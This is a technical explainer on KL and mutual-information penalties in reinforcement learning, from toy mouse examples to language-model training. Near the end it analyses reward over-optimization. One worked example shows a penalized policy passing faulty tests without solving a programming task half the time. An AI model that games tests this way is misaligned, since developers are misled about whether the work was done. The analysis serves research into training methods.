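Tiomkin and Tishby combine the recursion with the Bellman equation for value. Their solution sets the predicted distribution of the next action to uniform, although the definition requires the average of the policy over the possible next states, which is usually not uniform. With a uniform prediction, the penalty becomes the policy's KL divergence from uniform choice, so their simulations show the effect of control information.

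The simulated agent had to escape a maze of 625 cells. At β = 0.05 it took the short path through a narrow door, and at β = 0.005 it took a longer route. The information penalty rose near corners and peaked at the entrance to the door, where a wrong move does the most harm. Tiomkin and Tishby suggest choosing a processor for the agent that can handle this peak, because one that can handle only the average would fail at the door.

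They also derive a recursion for the information that flows from actions to states, which measures how much the agent can influence its environment, and they maximize this information. In a simulated city without walls, the location with the highest value also had the shortest average distance to every other block, which would make it a good site for a fire station.

### What a KL penalty counts

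The table gives totals in nats for three mice over ten rounds. The state is the side the cheese is on, and the reference is a coin flip. Information-to-go covers the ten rounds after the current one.

| | Cheese moves at random, mouse finds it | Cheese stays put, mouse finds it | Cheese moves at random, mouse always turns left |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the coin flip | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
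| Decision part of information-to-go | 6.93 | 6.93 | 0 |
| Information-to-go | 6.93 | 13.86 | 0 |
| Directed information | 6.93 | 0.69 | 0 |

A KL penalty with a fixed reference measures control information (the top row), which excludes the environment's response. It penalizes every departure from π0, whether or not the departure depended on the state or was predictable from the agent's earlier moves.

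For a reference that is the same in every state, the average charge per step splits exactly:

average KL(π‖π0) = I(S;A) + KL(π̄‖π0)

where π̄ is the policy's average action distribution. The mouse that finds the cheese incurs all of its charge through the mutual information, and the mouse that always turns left incurs all of it through the other term. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) uses the resulting inequality to show that a KL penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information. The two are equal only when the reference is the policy's own average action, so a designer who wants to charge the agent only for using the state has to let the reference change with the policy.

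## What changes when the reference policy is learned too?

For a given policy, the policy's own average action distribution, π̄, gives the smallest KL penalty of any reference that ignores the state, because any other reference π0 adds KL(π̄‖π0) to the penalty. An agent that chooses its reference together with its policy therefore in effect maximizes return minus τ times I(S;A), the mutual information between state and action, at each step. The mouse that always turns left no longer incurs a penalty, because its action doesn't depend on the state.

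Still and Precup, in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, treat an action as a lossy summary of the state. If one action is best in a large group of states, the agent doesn't need to distinguish them. Among policies with the same return, Still and Precup prefer the one whose actions carry the least information about the state. Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, reach the same objective through control as inference, where choosing the prior over actions as well as the policy can raise the variational bound.

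### Alternating between policy and reference

No formula gives the best policy and the best reference together, but each is easy to compute from the other. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which comes from information theory, alternates between two updates:

π(a|s) ∝ π0(a) exp(β Q(s,a)) and π0(a) = Σ p(s) π(a|s)

where p(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s.

Suppose the cheese is on the left 75% of the time, and let β = log 2. With a coin flip as the reference, the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, so it goes left 65% of the time on average. If we make that average the new reference and keep repeating the update, the average rises to 74%, then 79%, and eventually settles at 11/12, or 91.7%. The next table compares this result with that of a fixed coin-flip reference, and includes results for β = 0.5, which penalizes information more heavily.

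| | β = log 2, coin flip | β = log 2, learned reference | β = 0.5, coin flip | β = 0.5, learned reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left when cheese is left | 0.8 | 0.978 | 0.731 | 1 |
| Goes left when cheese is right | 0.2 | 0.733 | 0.269 | 1 |
| Finds the cheese | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.731 | 0.75 |
| Information cost (nats) | 0.193 | 0.062 | 0.111 | 0 |

At β = log 2, learning the reference leaves the success rate at 80% but cuts the information penalty by two thirds. The mouse now makes most of its mistakes when the cheese is on the right, the less common side. Once β falls to ½ log 3 (0.549) or below, looking for the cheese isn't worth the penalty, and the mouse always goes left. Penalizing information more heavily has therefore made the mouse deterministic, whereas with a fixed coin flip as the reference it would have made the mouse more random.

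Leibfried and Grau-Moya prove that the alternation converges to an optimum if p(s) and the values of future states stay fixed. Starting from a uniform policy over N actions, the average shortfall over M rounds is at most log N/(βM), which is 1/M for the mouse at β = log 2. The initial policy must give every action some probability, because an action with zero probability in the reference stays at zero in every later round.

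#### Why the usual convergence proofs fail

Value iteration updates each state using only the values of the states that can follow it. The soft Bellman equation has this form when the reference is fixed, which let Fox and colleagues show that repeated updates bring any two guesses closer together. If the reference is learned, the penalty in one state depends on behaviour in every other state. For the mouse, the penalty for going left when the cheese is on the left becomes smaller if the mouse also goes left when the cheese is on the right. In a task with many steps, changing the policy also changes how often the agent visits each state, and so changes the weights in the average that defines the reference.

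Leibfried and Grau-Moya avoid the problem of changing weights by using a state distribution that doesn't depend on the policy, as Tishby and Polani had done. Their proof still covers only one round of value updates, with the alternation running inside it. On a 16 × 16 grid, the full procedure did converge. When β was small, each state's value under a fixed uniform reference was that of moving at random, while under the learned reference it was that of following the best policy that ignores the state.

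### Atari games and simulated robots

*Soft Q-Learning with Mutual-Information Regularization* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Vrancx, 2019) turned the two updates into a learning algorithm called MIRL. After each step, the agent moves its reference slightly towards its policy in the current state. It uses the reference to compute soft values and to sample exploratory actions. The algorithm raises β as the errors in the action values shrink.

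In a 3 × 20 corridor with the goal at the right-hand end, MIRL outperformed Q-learning and soft Q-learning. In an 8 × 8 grid, the agent had to move left exactly once, which tested whether a learned reference would suppress a rare but necessary action. MIRL did about as well there as the other methods.

Grau-Moya and colleagues then trained MIRL, soft Q-learning and DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) on 19 Atari games for 50 million steps each. They scaled the scores so that random play was 0% and human play was 100%. MIRL's median score was about 30% higher than soft Q-learning's and 50% higher than DQN's. MIRL reached soft Q-learning's final median in about half as many steps.

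They also compared the best score that each method reached at any point in training, a common measure that they acknowledge isn't very robust. The results varied widely between games:

| | DQN | Soft Q-learning | MIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over 19 games | 356% | 389% | 413% |
| Games with the best score | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Up'n Down | 183% | 231% | 394% |
| Star Gunner | 653% | 681% | 575% |

MIRL differs from soft Q-learning in how it explores and how it computes values. To separate these effects, Grau-Moya and colleagues let soft Q-learning explore with a learned reference on eight of the games. Its performance improved slightly but stayed below MIRL's, so most of MIRL's advantage came from how it computes values. They also note that MIRL could fail when an action is useful only once and brings a large penalty everywhere else, because the action's reference probability may become so low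 that the agent never discovers its use.

These experiments show that a learned reference can speed up learning, but not that playing well takes little information. As β rises, the penalty's weight falls and MIRL approaches ordinary Q-learning.

Leibfried and Grau-Moya's algorithm for continuous actions, MIRACLE, keeps the penalty at a constant weight. It is a version of soft actor-critic in which an additional network learns the average action distribution from stored experience. They tested it on eight simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, against a version of soft actor-critic that differed only in using a fixed uniform reference. MIRACLE consistently did better on the simpler robots. Results on the complex robots were mixed. The clearest gain among them was on a four-legged robot called Ant, though in one of the ten Ant runs the reward began to fall late in training.

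Leibfried and Grau-Moya attribute the mixed results to MIRACLE favouring actions close to past ones, which may not be the best. The stored actions come from older versions of the policy, so the reference can also lag behind the policy's current average. When it does, the penalty exceeds the mutual information.

### How a higher price can remove randomness

The mouse that stops looking when the information penalty grows is an example of a general effect. *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (Enami and Kashima, 2025) analyses this effect for systems in which the next state is a linear function of the state and the control input, plus noise. Costs are quadratic, and the reference policy is a bell curve whose width the agent chooses separately at each step.

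The effect already appears with a single step in one dimension. Let the agent's position x vary around zero with variance 4. The agent chooses a push u, which has a cost of ½u², and its final distance from zero has a cost of ½(x + u)². Without an information penalty, the best push is −x/2. With a price of τ per nat and a learned reference, Enami and Kashima's formulas give the following:

| Price τ | Average push | Variance of added noise | Mutual information (nats) | Noise variance with an entropy bonus |
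|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.375x | 0.188 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.25x | 0.25 | 0.347 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −0.125x | 0.188 | 0.144 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An entropy bonus adds more noise as τ rises, but under the mutual-information penalty the noise first grows and then disappears. Noise makes the push less predictable from the position, which lowers the mutual information. As the push depends less on position, noise has less mutual information to remove, and at τ = 2 it would only add to the cost.

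For problems with many steps and dimensions, Enami and Kashima prove two sufficient conditions:

- If τ is small enough, every optimal policy responds to the state and adds noise in every direction of control. This result requires that each direction affect future costs and that the uncontrolled dynamics be invertible.
- If τ is large enough, the unique optimum is a fixed sequence of inputs that ignores the state. This holds even for an unstable system that drifts away without feedback, because the information needed to stabilize it costs more than the drift.

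Between these two ranges, the optimal policy may be random in some directions and fixed in others. As τ increases, total mutual information never rises, but the policy's randomness can rise or fall.

Enami and Kashima illustrated this with a two-dimensional system over five steps. At τ = 10⁻⁶, the alternating updates kept some variance in the reference at every step, and at τ = 10⁴ they removed all of it. At τ = 1 and τ = 100, some steps kept variance in only one direction. The gap between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁴ also shows how conservative the two conditions are. The alternating updates approach policies that neither update would change, but these policies may not be optimal.

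The analysis applies to privacy. If an eavesdropper can see the control inputs but not the state, the mutual information measures how much each input reveals about the current state. A designer can protect the state by raising τ, but this won't necessarily make the inputs look more random.

### Policy complexity and reaction time

Psychologists use the same quantity to study the limits of human attention and memory. In research on policy compression, Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman measure the complexity of a person's policy by I(S;A) and report that people balance it against reward. Reaction times suggest a similar limit. In 1952, W. E. Hick found that the time people take to choose a response grows roughly in proportion to the information they need to choose it.

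Wu and Sims (2026) combine these ideas in MI-SARSA, a learning model described in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*. The model uses a running average of its actions as its reference. After each action, it subtracts a multiple of log[π(a|s)/π0(a)] from the reward, then updates its action values in the usual way. Its predicted reaction time in a state is a constant plus a multiple of KL(π(·|s)‖π0).

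For the mouse with the learned reference at β = log 2, this divergence is 0.034 nats when the cheese is on the left and 0.147 nats when it is on the right. The model therefore predicts a slower reaction when the cheese is on the unusual side.

Wu and Sims tested the model on two small grids. In Frozen Lake the agent had to avoid holes, and in Cliff Walking it had to pass along the edge of a cliff. They varied the weight of the information penalty between 0 and 5, with 50 runs at each setting. Policies with higher mutual information earned higher returns. When the penalty was high, predicted reaction times fell to the baseline in most states but stayed longer near the holes, near the goal and along the path above the cliff, where mistakes do the most harm.

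In another test, the agent spent 100 episodes on each of 20 maps in sequence. With a small information penalty, its return fell sharply after each change of map. A large penalty made the transitions smoother but lowered the final return. With very large penalties, the return rose after a change, but Wu and Sims point out that the agent may have been learning too slowly to finish learning the previous map.

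Wu and Sims simulated the model but did not fit it to human data. Predicted reaction times fall as information is penalized more heavily because the model defines reaction time through the information penalty. A real test would compare the predictions with people's reaction times state by state.

### Saving bits by predicting observations

A learned reference can also depend on the past, as in directed information, so that the penalty does not apply to what the agent could already predict.

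Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, limit the information that an agent takes from the whole sequence of observations in an episode. Their agent, RPC, has three parts. An encoder φ compresses each state s into a random summary z, a policy chooses the action from z, and a model m predicts the next summary from the current summary and action. The charge for the next observation is

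λ [log φ(z'|s') − log m(z'|z,a)]

where λ is the price of information. Averaged over z', the bracket is the KL divergence of the encoder's output from the model's prediction, so the model serves as a learned reference for the summaries. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as paying for the bits in an observation and getting a refund for those the agent predicted. The algorithm adjusts λ to keep the agent within its information budget.

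The agent can reduce the information penalty by improving its predictions or by staying in predictable situations. In a driving simulation, agents with small bit budgets overtook fewer cars. In a version without overtaking, they stayed farther behind the car ahead. The agent used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, and it could avoid this by following at more than 30 metres.

On a simulated walking robot with 0.3 bits per observation, RPC reached a return of 3,562. A method with a recurrent network, which can also use the past, reached 1,978. Two methods that compress each observation separately reached about 530.

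An agent that predicts well should also cope better when observations are missing. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that acting on predictions alone lowers the expected return by at most R_max √(C/2), where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the information per episode in nats. With C = 0.02, the loss is at most 10% of R_max. But at 0.3 bits per observation, C passes 2 nats after about ten observations, and the bound no longer rules out losing everything. The experiments are better evidence. When Eysenbach and colleagues randomly removed observations from two simulated robots, RPC kept more of its reward than the other methods. Compressed policies for Ant also coped better with heavier bodies and more slippery ground.

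The robustness has a price, since policies that use few bits often earn less on the task they trained on.

### References that receive part of the input

Between a reference that ignores the state and one that receives everything, a designer can choose which inputs to withhold. Let D be the part of the input that the reference receives and G the part that only the policy receives. The average charge then splits in the same way as for a reference that ignores the state:

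average KL(π‖π0) = I(G;A | D) + average KL(π̄(·|D) ‖ π0(·|D))

Here π̄(·|D) is the policy's average action distribution across situations with the same D. The upper bound in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* therefore applies only to the information the agent takes from G. If G is the goal, the KL penalty limits how much information about the goal the agent's actions contain.

Suppose an agent in a T-shaped maze walks ten steps up a corridor and then turns left or right, depending on which side the goal is. If it always chooses correctly among four moves, its KL penalty against a uniform reference is 11 log 4 = 15.2 nats. A learned reference that receives the agent's position but not its goal can learn to walk up the corridor, which reduces the penalty there to zero. At the junction, this reference gives left and right equal probability, so the agent's penalty is log 2, or 0.693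 nats. The other 14.6 nats of the penalty against the uniform reference came from behaviour that both goals require.

#### Finding the states where the goal matters

In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) call places like the junction "decision states." During training, they penalize the agent for using information about the goal, so that it develops habits that work for many goals. In one test, the agent had to find an object in one of several connected rooms. After training on small rooms, it succeeded in 81% of trials in larger rooms, compared with 56% for a standard agent and 44% for an agent with the same network but no penalty. In still larger rooms, the rates were 61%, 36% and 24%.

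Goyal and colleagues also rewarded a new agent for visiting states where the first agent's KL penalty was high. In five-room mazes, the new agent reached the goal 85% of the time, compared with 54% for a curiosity-based method. In three-room mazes, the curiosity-based method did slightly better, 95% to 90%.

In *InfoBot*, the agent compresses the goal into a random code, and the penalty is the code's KL divergence from a fixed Gaussian. This is only an upper bound on the goal information that reaches the actions. A penalty measured against the paper's ideal reference, which averages the policy over all goals weighted by their original probabilities, can also overstate this information. Once the agent is in the left arm of the T, its position already shows that its goal is on the left. The ideal reference still gives turning back the same probability as continuing, so each further step adds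 another 0.693 nats to the penalty.

#### Habits of movement

*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* tested references that received only information about the robot's body, such as its joint angles. The policy also received information about the task. These body-only references considerably sped up learning for complex robots that earned rewards only on reaching a target. They had little or no effect when the robot was simple or the reward guided it throughout the task. A reference that received everything the policy did was less useful because it could copy the policy.

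When a four-legged robot walked from target to target, the KL penalty was low between targets and spiked near them, where the robot had to stop and turn. These spikes suggest where the robot used information about its task, though a poorly trained reference policy could also produce them.

The same researchers trained agents on 30 visual tasks with 648 possible actions. Even a reference that received no input beat the uniform one. It learned to move forward about 70% of the time and backward about 10%. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the 648 actions with a small, hand-picked set. Much of the KL penalty against the uniform reference had therefore reflected which actions were useful in general.

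*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the approach to references built from reusable modules, each covering a different aspect of behaviour. The aim is to capture patterns of walking and handling objects that recur across tasks and goals, so that an agent can apply them to new tasks.

The bound on goal information is useful only if the goal varies. If an agent has the same goal in every episode, a reference policy that receives all of the input except the goal can copy the agent's policy exactly, and the KL penalty falls to zero however well the agent pursues that goal.

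## What does the KL penalty do in language-model training?

Most language-model training uses a reference policy that isn't trained along with the agent. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each one from a distribution that depends on the text so far. It first learns to predict existing text. Developers then often train it further with reinforcement learning, and the reference π0 is usually a copy of the model from just before that stage.

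The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is a complete response. The reward usually comes only at the end. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In training with verifiable rewards, the usual method for reasoning tasks, it comes from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem or runs tests on code.

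Choosing a token simply appends it to the text, so Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model text generation as a process with deterministic dynamics. Conditioning on success and maximizing penalized return therefore give the same policy. For a prompt x and a response y, it is the exponential tilt of the reference:

π\*(y|x) = π0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ) / Z(x)

*Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to single tokens. When the penalty is weak and the reward is pass or fail, the ideal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by the factor by which that token raises the chance of passing. Suppose the reference solves a problem 1% of the time, but 5% of the time after a certain first token. The ideal policy writes that token five times as often, increasing its log-probability by log 5 = 1.61 nats. The remaining tokens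 of any correct response that starts this way add log 20 = 3.00 nats, for a total of 4.61.

### Collapse and Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the best response, or on several if they tie. Better exploration or a perfect reward function wouldn't prevent this, because the objective doesn't reward variety. They cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code in which models trained this way produced less fluent or less varied text.

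With the penalty, the optimum is a Bayesian posterior with the original model as the prior. Korbak and colleagues use this to separate the choice of target distribution from the method of approximating it. KL-regularized training approximates the posterior by adjusting the model's weights, but generating responses and filtering out the bad ones can approximate it too. They also cite a method that minimizes a different divergence from its target, isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, and works about as well. From this, they conclude that matching a distribution, not maximizing reward, explains the success of KL-regularized training. But the target still depends on someone's preferences about responses, so the comparison doesn't show that the reward is unnecessary.

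In RLHF experiments, average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The exponential tilt produces exactly this relation if rewards under the reference policy follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, since average reward then rises by σ√(2·KL). This may be only part of the explanation, because a model partway through training need not follow the tilt.

The penalty doesn't guarantee variety either. Suppose the reference writes one correct solution 0.9% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. With equal rewards, the ideal policy keeps their odds at nine to one. If their rewards differ by 0.1 and τ is 0.01, the odds shift toward the higher-reward solution by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) shows that common settings, such as a weak penalty with equal verifiable rewards, tend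 to define concentrated target distributions, so even a perfect optimizer would collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to the expected-return objective, which the KL penalty only opposes, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability.

The loss of variety shows up when a model gets several attempts at a problem. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how training often improves the success rate of a single attempt but lowers the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds.

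### Sampling instead of training

If the ideal policy is a posterior, one can sample from it without changing the model. This is useful when a company sells access to a model but keeps its weights private. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) runs 15 copies of an agent on the same task in parallel. At certain steps, a separate network trained on earlier runs of the unmodified agent estimates how well each copy will do. The method then drops some of the unpromising copies and duplicates promising ones, with probabilities that bring the group closer to the posterior.

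Hwang and colleagues tested this on online shopping (WebShop), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and Minecraft-style crafting tasks (TextCraft). They mainly compared it with running 15 independent copies and keeping the best result.

| Task and model | One run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| SciWorld, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
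| TextCraft, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft, GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

In the last row, Agentic Monte Carlo did worse than independent runs. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's short, confident attempts gave the network too little variety to learn from, so it discarded some good ones. On SciWorld, with the same small model, Agentic Monte Carlo began to outperform GRPO at 25 copies. GRPO is a widely used training algorithm that generates a group of responses to each prompt and scores each against the group's average.

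The method only approximates the posterior. Its network predicts ordinary future reward instead of the soft value, and the scores are for the best of the 15 runs rather than a random draw from the posterior. An agent's tools may also respond at random, in which case conditioning on success again differs from maximizing penalized return. The bias towards luck does less harm here than in training, because the method selects among runs that have already happened and can keep a lucky one.

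### The least cost of certain success

For a pass-or-fail reward, the information cost has a simple minimum. Let p be the probability that the reference passes, and let π be any policy that always passes. Every passing response y has reference probability p · π0(y|pass), so

KL(π‖π0) = log(1/p) + KL(π ‖ π0(·|pass))

The last term is zero when π keeps the reference's relative odds among passing responses. The minimum KL divergence from the reference for a policy that always passes is therefore log(1/p), which is 4.61 nats at p = 0.01 and 0.69 nats at p = 0.5. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that rejection sampling, drawing from the reference until a response passes, produces the policy with this minimum divergence. The minimum is the logarithm of the expected number of draws, 1/p, as in Ortega and colleagues' search at infinite β.

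Success rates below 100% cost less. The table gives the least cost in nats.

| Success rate after training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.82 | 1.76 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 4.50 | 2.22 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 0.69 |

The minimum KL divergence from the reference model needed to guarantee success measures how unlikely the reference was to succeed. It doesn't depend on the length of the response or on how much computation the trained model uses. Suppose a developer first trains the model on worked examples, which raises its probability of success, p, from 0.01 to 0.5, and then uses the result as the reference. The minimum divergence falls from 4.61 to 0.69 nats, even if the final model behaves identically in both cases.

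*Beyond Normalization* (2026) uses the constant Z(x) to gauge each prompt's difficulty. With rewards of 0 and 1, Z = 1 − p + p·exp(1/τ), so for a given τ, Z depends on the prompt only through p.

A policy can also diverge from the reference more than is necessary to give correct responses. If the reference passes 1% of the time and the trained model always gives one correct response that had a probability of one in a million under the reference, the KL divergence is 13.82 nats. Of these, 9.21 come from always choosing that response over the other correct ones.

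Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, even without a penalty, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Each update reweights responses the model already produces, and the reward doesn't favor one correct response over another. The result requires a convex family of policies and other idealized conditions. The loss of variety that Li and colleagues describe suggests that real training doesn't fully meet them.

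### Best-of-n sampling

A simple way to improve responses without training is to generate n of them and keep the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n−1)/n, though many papers state that it is exactly this value.

In the counterexample, the reference policy gives a good or bad response with equal probability. Best-of-n fails only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. With four draws, the true KL divergence is 0.459 nats and the formula gives 0.636. With 100 draws, the true value is 0.693 and the formula gives 3.615. The true value can't exceed log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

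At p = 0.01, best-of-100 passes 63% of the time and has a KL divergence of 2.27 nats. With a pass-or-fail reward and ties broken at random, this is the smallest KL divergence possible at that success rate, because best-of-100 changes only the balance between passing and failing responses. The formula is nearly exact when every response has its own reward and the n draws rarely repeat a response.

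Choosing the highest-reward response out of n doesn't generally reproduce the exponential tilt. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes instead choosing one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the response's reward and τ is a temperature. The KL divergence of the exponentially tilted policy from the resulting policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, with τ = 1 and n = 10, it is at most 0.027 nats.

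### Estimating the penalty

There are too many possible responses to calculate the KL divergence exactly, so developers estimate it from the responses the model generates. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio log(π/π0) of each token. Another, K3, is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π0/π. If π is a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and π0 is a fair coin, K1 is 0.470 for heads and −0.916 for tails, while K3 is 0.095 for heads and 0.584 for tails. Both average 0.193 nats under π, which is the true KL divergence, but K3 varies less and is never negative.

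A KL estimator with the right average can still push training in the wrong direction. When a model changes, each response's log-ratio and frequency both change. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, which accounts for the changing frequency, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it directly, which accounts only for the changing log-ratio. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared these options by training two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on maths problems.

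| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty adds noise but has no average effect. GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss. The average gradient of K3 is that of the reverse-order divergence, KL(π0‖π), applied to each token, which may explain why this setting remains stable.

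Putting K1 in the reward gave the best results. At a penalty weight of 0.05, the Qwen model did 6% better on maths than with K3 in the loss, and 19% better on science questions outside its training. The Llama model did 16% better on maths and 4% better on the science questions. Shah and colleagues also found that stronger penalties lowered performance.

The bias affects training more than measurement. Both estimators give the correct KL divergence on average when the responses are sampled from the trained model. But training with a KL penalty of a given weight may not optimize the objective that the developers wrote down.

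GRPO also changes the penalty's relative strength from prompt to prompt, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. In a large group, the gap between the rewards for passing and failing becomes 2 when the model passes half the time and about 10 when it passes 1% of the time. The same penalty weight is therefore about five times weaker, relative to reward, on the harder prompt.

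### Reverse and forward KL

The information cost, KL(π‖π0), is called the reverse KL in this field. The forward KL, KL(π0‖π), averages over the reference's responses, so it becomes large when the trained model stops producing responses that the reference often produced. Suppose the reference uses two correct methods equally often and the trained model uses one of them 99.9% of the time. The reverse KL is then 0.685 nats and the forward KL is 2.76 nats. As the trained model's use of the other method approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL can't rise above 0.693 nats.

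Best-of-n sampling shows the same asymmetry. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of n − 1 − log n on the forward KL of best-of-n. For n = 100, this bound is 94.4 nats, compared with 3.6 for the reverse KL.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the forward and reverse KL during reasoning training. They first trained a maths model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty, until its score on unseen competition problems peaked. They then continued training from the peak model with various KL penalty weights, using that model as the reference. Weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall in the score. A weight of 1 prevented the fall, but the model stopped improving. After 100 steps, stronger penalties had sharply reduced the reverse KL but had reduced the forward KL much less, and it remained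 large.

Huang and colleagues infer that the model had narrowed to a few of the patterns the reference produces, a narrowing that the reverse KL hardly penalizes. They add a correct response from the reference to every group of training responses and adjust the objective to match. This kept the model improving for longer.

Forward KL also predicts how much a model forgets. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on a new task without a penalty, then tested their older abilities. In a small image-classification experiment, a curve based on forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for reverse KL. In language models, forward KL explained 71%. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls the result surprising because the KL divergence is measured on the new task's prompts, not on the tasks the model forgets.

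Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to imitate only its own correct responses, and it forgot roughly as little as one trained with GRPO. Learning from its own responses therefore seems to protect a model's abilities. In the image experiment, imitating the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

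### Long responses and short decisions

The penalty on a response is a sum over its tokens. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*) argue that it therefore constrains some skills more than others. They divide a model's work into writing a solution, which takes hundreds of tokens, and deciding whether to stop or try again, which they treat as a single choice. If every token departs from the reference by 0.01 nats, a 500-token solution adds 5 nats to the penalty and the decision adds 0.01. The penalty would then keep how the model writes solutions close to the reference and leave it freer to learn when to retry.

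Zhao and colleagues trained models to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, then tested them on other sizes. On three-digit by nine-digit problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning got 34% right, while a model trained to imitate solutions containing self-corrections got none right. The reinforcement-learning model still rejected 40–60% of its wrong answers on hard problems, while the imitation model rejected almost none. This comparison doesn't isolate the KL penalty, because they didn't train the same model with and without it.

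The argument also assumes that departures are about equally large at every token. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a similar assumption explicit. It studies models trained without correct answers and rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own responses. Such a model could earn rewards by replacing its reasoning with a stock pattern. The paper proves that the KL would then grow at least in proportion to length, if the model departs from the reference by some minimum amount at a fixed fraction of positions.

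Successful behaviour needn't have this form, since log(1/p) doesn't depend on the length of the response. If passing depends entirely on a decision to retry that the reference policy makes 1% of the time, that decision accounts for all 4.61 nats, and the hundreds of tokens around it can add nothing to the KL.

### Over-optimizing a reward

In RLHF, the original purpose of the penalty was to limit the damage from errors in the reward model, which is most reliable on text like its training data. Earlier experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that performance on the true objective eventually fell as the KL divergence grew. Researchers call this over-optimization.

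Kwa and colleagues show that keeping the KL divergence small doesn't always stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. It can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that overestimates become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Suppose the original model produces rewards above a large number t with probability 1/t². A policy that produces them with probability 10/t adds at least about 10 to the average reward. When t is one million, the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, and it approaches zero as t grows. The policy's average reward can therefore be made arbitrarily high while the policy is no more useful than the original model.

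By contrast, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They warn that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

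A pass-or-fail reward can't have this problem, because no response can earn more than a pass, but it can still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the reference solves a programming task properly 1% of the time and passes faulty tests without solving it another 1% of the time. Among policies that always pass, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference does each half the time. Its divergence is log 50 ≈ 3.91 nats, while solving the task properly every time requires at least log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats. The penalty therefore favours exploiting the tests half the time over always solving the task, which is contrary to the developer's intention.

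Huang and colleagues found over-optimization even when the checker was sound. Their model's training reward kept rising while its score on new problems fell, although both were based on correct answers. Over-optimization therefore also occurs without the reward models in which researchers first studied it, and the usual KL penalty didn't solve it in these runs.

### Does reasoning training still use the penalty?

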